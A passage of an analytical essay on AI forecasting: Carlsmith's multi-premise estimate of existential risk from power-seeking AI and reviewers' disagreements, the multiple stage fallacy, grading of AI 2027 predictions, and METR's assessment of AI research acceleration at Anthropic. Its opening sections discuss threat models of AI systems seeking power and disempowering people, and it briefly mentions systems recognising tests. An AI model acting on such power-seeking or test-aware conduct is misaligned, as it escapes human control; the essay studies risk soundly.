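Thorstad's total is so low because his estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment are 400 and 80 times lower than Carlsmith's, a combined factor of 32,000. He doubted that AI systems would tend to seek power at all, and that people would permanently lose power.

Without Thorstad, the highest total in the table is still about 160 times the lowest. The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of five on alignment difficulty, nearly five on disempowerment and three on timelines, but by less than two on incentives. Lifland and Carlsmith gave the same probability for timelines, yet Lifland's total is six times Carlsmith's, mostly because he gave disempowerment twice the probability and alignment difficulty nearly twice.

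Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a shorter version from Carlsmith's appendix. Its three factors are timelines, alignment difficulty and whether the deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's values were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares put them at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and thought even that was probably too low. His result is 17 times Carlsmith's, with timelines contributing a factor of 1.3, alignment difficulty 2.7 and the final step 4.8. Soares expected a sufficiently capable system to need little more than its own thinking and an internet connection to defeat everyone else, so he saw little room for people to notice a failure and correct it.

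The format therefore shows readers clearly where people disagree, but it does little to settle the disagreement. Debating when AI will arrive would leave most of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith in place.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall probability of 65%. He and Soares both worried about what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. A forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely, even one that does happen, by breaking it into enough stages and multiplying their probabilities.

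People are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Suppose each of six steps is really 97% likely, but the forecaster never goes above 90%. The true product is 83%, but the forecaster gets 53%. With ten steps the figures are 74% and 35%, so the error grows with the number of steps.

A forecaster may also fail to update on the earlier steps. If society is equally likely to be careless, with an 80% chance of each step towards disaster, or careful, with a 20% chance, then each step looks 50% likely at the start. Multiplying 50% for each of three steps gives a naive answer of 12.5%. But once one step has happened, society is probably careless, and the next step is 68% likely. After two steps, the third is 76% likely. The correct product is 26%, about twice the naive answer, and with six steps it is more than eight times the naive answer.

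The reviewers' estimates are weak evidence of such a common cause. Their estimates are positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, so reviewers who were more pessimistic about one premise tended to be more pessimistic about others. A dozen people are too few to show much, and each may still have conditioned correctly. But a general outlook, such as a belief that institutions respond badly to danger, can affect several answers at once.

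Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith agreed that the product of his probabilities was a lower bound for this reason, but he doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk.

Soares and Lifland also objected to the direction of the argument. In Carlsmith's version, humanity survives if any one of the premises is false, which makes survival look easy. Soares thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. Lifland compared the problem to a board game, where a good player aims for a position that is nearly sure to win. The equivalent here is a world where no developer is likely to deploy a system that takes over. He argued that people who think about how one system might fail overlook how many developers there could be.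 If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of a disastrous deployment, the chance of at least one is 64%.

Carlsmith accepted that the report could have put more emphasis on reaching such a stable state. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse AI that works as intended. He also pointed out that using few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how much an argument assumes. Some events do require many things to happen, and experienced forecasters often break questions down because people tend to overestimate the chance that a dramatic event will follow from a suggestive first step. Businesses also use this method to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, though they can measure each step thousands of times.

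To test his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote it with three premises and also in terms of survival, and got about 5% each time. He conceded that this is weak evidence, because he already knew the answer and deliberately kept the versions consistent. A better test is to have someone else use the same structure. Kokotajlo's inputs raise the product from 5% to 44%, and his allowance for what the structure misses multiplies that by another 1.5. Most of his disagreement with Carlsmith was therefore about the premises, though the structure may well lower estimates too.

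### Ten steps to less than 1%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies probabilities to argue that AGI will come late. It was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, which defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This definition includes physical jobs, so it is harder to meet than one that covers only office work.

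| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AI costs under $25 an hour for work equal to a person's | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not cause a fatal delay | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause one, for example by advising caution | 90% |
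| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** |

The probability that running costs fall far enough lowers the result most. Setting it to 100% would raise the result to 2.5%. The probabilities for learning speed and for chip and power production have the next largest effects. Removing all five possible causes of delay would raise the result only to about 1%.

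The 16% depends on an estimate that matching a human brain takes 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith's central estimate, which Cotra used, was 10^15. With the higher figure as their midpoint, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI was unlikely to be efficient enough by 2043. They gave about a 20% chance that it would need less than a thousandth of the brain's computation. A reader who experimented with their online calculator found that this chance largely determined the answer.

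Kokotajlo objected that their median for running cost was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, so a single AI worker that needed 10^20 operations per second would require 100,000 chips. GPT-4 was already writing text for far less than $25 an hour, although it could not do most jobs.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tested the estimate on driving. If driving uses 1% of the brain, the estimate implies that it should take at least 10^18 FLOP per second, but he thought self-driving cars used about 10^14. Sanders called this an excellent argument, but replied that 10^14 was still inside a suitably wide range and that the cars of 2023 coped badly with unfamiliar roads and rare situations. His point about the cars is fair, but a range spanning nine orders of magnitude is hard to contradict.

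Sanders also granted that GPT's success should make people expect AI sooner and with less computation, and that a framework tied to the brain could not cleanly account for this. He proposed that his critic would be right if GPT-5 or GPT-6 automated most remote work, and that he himself would be right if it took until GPT-8 or later. People still do most remote work, so his critic has not been proved right so far. But this test depends on how OpenAI names its products, and it barely tests the cost estimate, which has fared much worse than the overall forecast. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's correction should treat the cost step as nearly certain, and should also doubt that massive growth in chip production is necessary. Removing both steps raises the product from 0.4% to 5.4%. Anyone who also thinks AI already learns fast enough gets 14%.

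Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple stage fallacy and tried to avoid it. For example, they gave chips and power a probability of 46%, far higher than they would have given without assuming that the earlier steps had happened. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but thought their model left out no important alternative route.

Christiano disagreed, because many of the steps can compensate for one another. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and more capable AI can work with worse robots. He compared the method to giving the sum of five random quantities a one in 32 chance of being above its average, because each quantity would have to be above its own average. The sum is above average about half the time, since a high value can make up for a low one.

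Another commenter noticed that the list included shocks that could delay AI but none that could speed it up. He added three: an international race, an expensive AI system that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting AI back on track by 2043 raised the total to about 14%, and giving each 1% raised it to about 3%. The 5% figures are as arbitrary as any of the original estimates, and they assume that one shock could make up for decades of missing progress. Still, the forecasters agreed that including such events was reasonable and led to much higher numbers. The forecast could still come true, since the deadline is 17 years away and AI must also be able to do physical work. But 0.4% was far too precise for a calculation this sensitive to one estimate about the brain and to the routes to AI it left out.

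### Replacing single values with distributions

*Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a forum writer known as Froolow, applied the method Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used on the Fermi paradox to Carlsmith's premises. Froolow replaced Carlsmith's single probabilities with distributions based on a survey and concluded that we more likely than not live in a fairly safe world, with a headline risk of about 1.6%.

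Such a result can arise, for example, if Carlsmith's other values stay the same but the probabilities of alignment difficulty and disempowerment are each equally likely to be 10% or 70%, which still averages 40%.

| Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 70% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 70% | 15.7% |

The risk is below Carlsmith's 5.1% in three of the four cases, and the median is 2.2%, but the average is still 5.1%. As in the galaxy example, spreading out independent uncertainties lowers the typical result without changing the average. If the uncertainties are linked, so that both values are low or both high, the average rises to 8%. Carlsmith also tried drawing the premises' probabilities from ranges, and warned that this missed some of the correlations.

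The average is the right number for someone who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is, because it weights every case by its probability. When readers asked for error bars on the 0.4%, Sanders similarly replied that the event will either happen or not, and that the probability already expresses the uncertainty. Astronomers, by contrast, want to know how often a galaxy would be empty, which they cannot learn from an average number of civilisations. A distribution is still useful for AI risk because it shows how much people could gain by finding out which case is real. In the example, research that settled both questions would show the danger to be either three times higher than the average or less than half as high.

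The same choice arises when combining different people's estimates. The arithmetic mean of n estimates is their sum divided by n, while the geometric mean is the nth root of their product. Eleven of Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall probabilities definite enough to combine, if Soares's is taken as 77%.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven reviewers | 18% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
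| Without Thorstad | 20% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

High estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, while a single very low one can pull the geometric mean far down. Thorstad's answer alone cuts the geometric mean by two-thirds, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. If exactly one of the eleven is right and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean gives the chance of catastrophe. The geometric mean makes more sense if they are all interpreting the same evidence and tend to be wrong by some factor in either direction. Neither assumption fits people who disagree about how AI systems work, so anyone who quotes a combined figure should state which mean it is and show the spread of estimates.

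### Which premises events have tested

There is more new evidence about Carlsmith's timelines premise than about his other premises. He put the probability of APS systems by 2070 at 65%, and many forecasters now expect comparable systems decades before that. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his and Lifland's forecasts for the automated coder had moved earlier by about the same amount, which was more than a year in Kokotajlo's case. An automated coder need not be an APS system, but 65% by 2070 now looks low.

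Incentives have also become clearer, since companies are spending heavily on AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. People still disagree about whether this settles the premise. In one forum exchange, a critic offered to bet against anyone who still put its probability as low as 90%, because companies are plainly trying to build such systems. The other participant thought 90–95% was defensible, because a different kind of AI might be more competitive by the time APS systems are feasible. Carlsmith had not stated how strong the incentives must be.

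Setting both of these premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises his product from 5.1% to 9.9%. It should probably rise further, because the remaining premises depend on when advanced AI arrives. Part of his optimism about alignment came from having 50 years to work on it, and Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

The rest of the argument is harder to test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to related claims that researchers can investigate more directly. In place of strategic awareness, for example, it considers whether some AI systems know that they are AI systems and can tell whether they are in training or in use. Experiments can answer that, but a system that recognises a test may still not seek power. No AI system has caused anything like $1 trillion of damage by seeking power.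 Smaller failures are ambiguous evidence, since Carlsmith expected them whether or not people learn from the warnings.

Nobody will be able to score the final probability properly in 2070. If the catastrophe happens, there may be no one left to score it. If it does not, Garfinkel gave that outcome a probability of 99.6%, Carlsmith 95% in his original estimate and Soares 23%. Survival would therefore favour Carlsmith's estimate over Soares's by about four to one, but it would barely favour Garfinkel's over Carlsmith's, although their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than ten. Survival would not prove Soares wrong, because people might have survived by acting on warnings like his.

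## Scoring a model against later events

A grader can partly assess a forecast for 2028 before that year arrives, because forecasters usually also make predictions for the years in between. The grader can check those predictions as their dates pass, compare the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace, and see whether new measurements fall inside the forecaster's stated range. The AI Futures Project's work allows all these checks. The project has published a dated scenario, revised its model every few months, and forecast a quantity that METR then estimated.

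### Grading the predictions that have fallen due

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might develop from 2025 to the end of 2027, with figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the quantitative predictions with actual progress and estimated that, overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

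OpenAI's valuation shows how to calculate the pace of real events relative to the scenario. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted it would reach $500 billion in June, but it did so in October. The growth took six months instead of the predicted two, so its pace was about a third of the scenario's.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
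|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |
| Largest training run | Keeps growing | Probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising | Well behind |

The benchmark was one of the clearest misses. Scores started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The miss on AI's speed-up of research is harder to interpret, because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By the end of the year, AI was helping only as much as they had originally thought it was at the start.

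The score for the time horizon forecast depends on which version of the forecast is used. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve first shown on the project's website. A fair assessment includes both figures, because most readers saw only the curve.

Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, and the agents struggled to win users. The scenario had more misses by August 2026. Lifland and colleagues thought its section on the automation of coding in early 2026 was very accurate, but China had not merged its AI projects as predicted, and their largest error was on public concern about AI, as measured by the survey they had chosen. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found the same split in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario,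 *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Accurate forecasts of benchmarks and revenue are therefore little reason to trust the same forecaster on how governments will react.

In August the project raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. This does not show that progress sped up after February, because the forecasters had also dropped the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Removing a prediction as slow as the one for SWE-bench raises the average even if nothing else changes.

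A pace below 100% is also roughly what the forecasters should have expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander told readers to think of the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed. If so, events should move more slowly than the scenario about four times out of five. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028 and his co-authors' medians were later. A grade of 65% shows that the scenario was too fast, but judging the forecasters also requires comparing events with their medians.

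### How the choice of average changes the grade

Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they averaged over categories of prediction. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They thought the averages over categories were a better guide.

A made-up example shows how the gap arises. Suppose a scenario contains eight predictions about computing power, each with a pace of 0.9, plus one about benchmarks and one about AI's help with research, each with a pace of 0.2. The mean of the ten predictions is 0.76 and the median is 0.9, but averaging the three categories gives 0.43. The grader has to decide whether to count the eight predictions about computing power as eight pieces of evidence or as one. If all eight depend on the same building programme, counting them as one is closer to the truth.

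The choice matters because the project uses the grade to forecast. The scenario reached full coding automation about 21 months after publication and superintelligence about 33 months after. Dividing those waits by the pace gives new dates:

| Average used | Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average over categories | 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
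| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same grades can therefore give dates 11 months apart for coding and 18 months apart for superintelligence. The calculation also assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training computation and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so they moved their dates for the 65% pace about half a year to a year later.

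### Four versions of the successor model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the original timeline model with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. The first estimates when AI will automate coding, originally by extending METR's time horizon trend to a threshold. The second estimates when AI will become a superhuman AI researcher by matching the best human researchers at what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself, and the outcome depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

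| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation comes 3–5 years later than in the old model | Partly automated research speeds up progress less |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | METR's newer data show faster growth, and Kokotajlo lowers the threshold |
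| August 2026 | Medians for the automated coder are November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) | Coding speed-up and revenue join the time horizon as ways to set the threshold |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The rows in this table cover different milestones, so subtracting one from another can mislead. The old model forecast a superhuman coder, which is somewhat more demanding than an automated coder. A superhuman researcher normally comes later than either. Kokotajlo's August median for the superhuman researcher, around the end of 2028, is the figure to compare with November's.

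The December change is also a difference between two models' outputs, and the forecasters had never simply adopted those outputs. Lifland says the original model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder when his personal median was 2030, because he had added time for mistakes he had not yet found. His own forecast therefore moved by only about two years when the new model came out.

The shorter doubling time behind the April change came mostly from new measurements, since Kokotajlo and colleagues had switched to METR's updated set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

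In August the forecasters turned to coding speed-up because they were less unsure what value of it corresponds to an automated coder. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the speed-up is 2 and the gain is 1. The simple version of the method assumes that the gain doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo set the present speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the threshold at 20:

(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

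That gives May 2028 for the automated coder, but the present speed-up is hard to measure. Kokotajlo used 1.04, from a METR study, as a rough lower bound, while in April Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the other inputs unchanged, a speed-up of 1.04 moves the date to the spring of 2030, and a speed-up of 4 moves it to September 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizon, coding speed-up and revenue, gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. He had not worked out the dates in advance. However, one person chose the parameters for all three methods, and the methods share the rest of the model, including its forecast of effective compute. As with Cotra's anchors, an error in the shared part would shift all three dates together.

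The August update also stated for the first time that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The project's earlier notes had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. Readers therefore cannot tell how far the earlier medians allow for slowdowns.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Earlier evidence about AI's effect on research inside companies had come mostly from the companies themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks at the company between mid-August and late October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal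 data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling its access unprecedented. That access included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

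Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report, and METR could say when a finding depended on what was missing, which it did. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but outsiders can see only part of the evidence for them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this material could help other developers move faster. METR also warned that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

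METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

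Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for attributing so much to AI are among the redactions. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

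In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models carried little risk of catastrophe. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How firm the doubling is

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to past scores and tests how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. This guards against mistaking noise in the data for a change of pace. By April 2026, three of its four measures of AI ability showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

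The AECI data fit more than one growth pattern. A LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted well. Mowshowitz replies to a stronger version, in which Mythos was a jump and nothing else changed. He grants that data from the public models alone could support it, but says that data from the unreleased models do not.

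The AI Futures Project needed AI's share of the acceleration, which it put at a factor of 1.7. A simple way to get there is to raise the total to the power of 0.8, so that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a log scale. Applying that to the other estimates gives:

| Basis for the total | Total acceleration | Part due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's range | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
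| Jump with Mythos, then faster growth | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| High end of METR's range | 3 | 2.4 |

The 80% is itself a guess. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its part would be 1.4.

Cotra argues that even a doubling requires an enormous gain in researchers' productivity:

1. If better software normally supplies half to two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, doubling that growth without extra training computation requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She allows for 2 to 3.
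2. If labour and experiments matter equally to software research and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She guesses about 10 times in all.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Tadepalli draws the opposite conclusion from such numbers. By his calculation, if AI really made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that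 this implies a labour speed-up of only about 1.3-fold, enough to raise overall progress by 10–12%. He expects the true effect to be only a little larger.

Tadepalli also points to another possible cause, faster growth in the computation used for experiments. METR played down faster growth in training computation but did not rule this out. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computation for experiments as they become more productive. In one published model, doubling the growth rate of experimental computation raises overall progress by a factor of 1.24. Dividing AECI's 1.9 by that factor leaves about 1.5 for everything else, including AI. There are no public data on how fast Anthropic's experimental computation grew, so Tadepalli's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

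### Checking the result against the stated range

Kokotajlo made the most aggressive of the project's August forecasts, and he gave less than a 4% chance that AI would produce a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If the speed-up was in fact that large, it was very unlikely under his forecast and even less likely under his colleagues'.

The check has to allow for errors in the measurement too. Suppose someone who starts at 4% thinks that METR would report such a speed-up half the time if it were real and a tenth of the time if it were not. The chance of seeing the report is then

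0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 11.6%,

so the report is less surprising than 4% suggests. The probability that the speed-up is real rises to 0.02 ÷ 0.116, or 17%. If METR would report it wrongly only 2% of the time, that probability becomes 51%. How far a forecaster should move depends heavily on trust in an assessment whose best evidence is secret.

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast substantially. They left the model unchanged, discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate, and based the new forecast on the rest. They also tried several simpler methods.

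| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only matching runs | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

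The filtered model gives an earlier date than the straight-line method partly because it accounts for further automation. Its runs also usually have better research taste in September 2026, with the median run matching a median human researcher. Discarding runs that do not fit is a standard way to update a model, but here the remaining runs come from the tail of a model that had just missed badly, and they may match the new value for the wrong reasons. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May made the forecast slower. The simpler methods offer some protection because they do not use the full model, but most rely on Anthropic's data or its staff's impressions.

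The project looked for reasons for the miss in both the model's parameters and its structure but reached no firm conclusion. One leading explanation concerned coding by systems close to the automated coder. Using one of the simpler methods, the forecasters also inferred that each extra point on the capability index had begun to bring a larger speed-up than before. If so, the model's structure is at fault, though Tadepalli's objections suggest that the problem may be in the measurement instead.

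If METR is right, one of the model's apparent improvements made its forecast worse. In December 2025, the new model forecast coding automation years later than the original had, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before full automation. METR then found that this help was unexpectedly large. The original model had assumed more help partly because of a bug.

The grades also changed sharply. In the February grading, AI's speed-up of research was the weakest part of the *AI 2027* scenario, at about 17% of the predicted level. In November the project placed it five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the change may be real growth, but a quantity that can move from far behind the prediction to well ahead of it in nine months is too poorly measured to deserve much weight in a grade.

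### Who does the grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, choosing which measures and average to use and, later, which predictions to drop. Such choices can inflate a forecaster's score even without dishonesty. But Lifland and Kokotajlo used the lower average as their headline figure, and they published the spreadsheet so that others could redo the calculations.

Outside reviews of the AI 2027 scenario have reached very different verdicts. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review from autumn 2025, found that the scenario's predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress had taken six, a pace of just over 80%, though the reviewer acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared the scenario's time horizon, the length of research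 task that AI completes 80% of the time, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The scenario's figure was 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a gap that large takes more than two years to close.

Naam's comparison mixes two kinds of task. The scenario's time horizon extends the trend on METR's tidy tasks, whereas the companies' figures describe ordinary research work. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the scenario got METR's trend wrong, but good evidence against assuming that a system with a long horizon on METR's tasks can do equally long projects in a laboratory. The large gap matters because the forecast of full coding automation depends on that assumption. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most other forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress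 over the previous 18 months.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The November forecast applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes that timelines lengthen if companies or governments limit the pace. Anthropic has already announced a six-week delay to one training run. If companies slow down substantially and no such researcher appears in 2027, the forecast can't be marked wrong, because its condition was not met.

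The forecast can sometimes still be scored after a slowdown. If the researcher arrives in 2027 anyway, the forecast was right. If the slowdown causes a two-month delay, the forecast was wrong if nothing has arrived by the end of February 2028, while an arrival in January or February would leave the result unclear. The weak point is the two-month figure, because estimates of how long such measures delay progress have so far come largely from the project's own model. A forecaster who can choose the length of the delay afterwards can excuse almost any miss.

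The forecasters could prevent this by stating now which measures count as a substantial slowdown and how much time they would allow for each. They could also publish a second probability that includes the chance of a slowdown. Anyone could score that probability on the last day of 2027, whatever companies and governments had done.

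## Comparing models with experts, forecasters and trend lines

Events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Whether that makes it a good forecast depends on how other predictions did over the same years. Todd's October 2026 comparison is the broadest, covering professional forecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and his own predictions. He found that nearly everyone had predicted slower progress than occurred, and that mainly the company leaders had predicted faster progress. Those of his figures that can be checked mostly match their sources, but one needs correcting, and a survey of a different group gives a less one-sided result.

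### Superforecasters and domain experts

Superforecasters are people with proven records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks for 169 superforecasters and domain experts. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it later scored the 38 of 172 questions that had answers. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

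| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would raise that to about 65 to 1.

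The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but there their optimism made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable power was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' better record on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI.

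Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend continues. The group median was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. It also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the tournament results don't help in choosing between Garfinkel's and Soares's estimates of catastrophe.

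### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the same institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. Todd joined it as a forecaster. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the LEAP experts' forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers.

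| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, 2027 | 55% (LEAP experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 (AI Digest) | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest) | 80.9% |
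| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% (AI Digest) | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions), end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest) | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest) | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Revenue here means annualised revenue, the latest month's sales times 12.

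The AI Digest group forecast benchmark scores well, though it overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. Its least accurate forecast was for revenue, because many respondents assumed growth of two- to threefold a year and the companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later.

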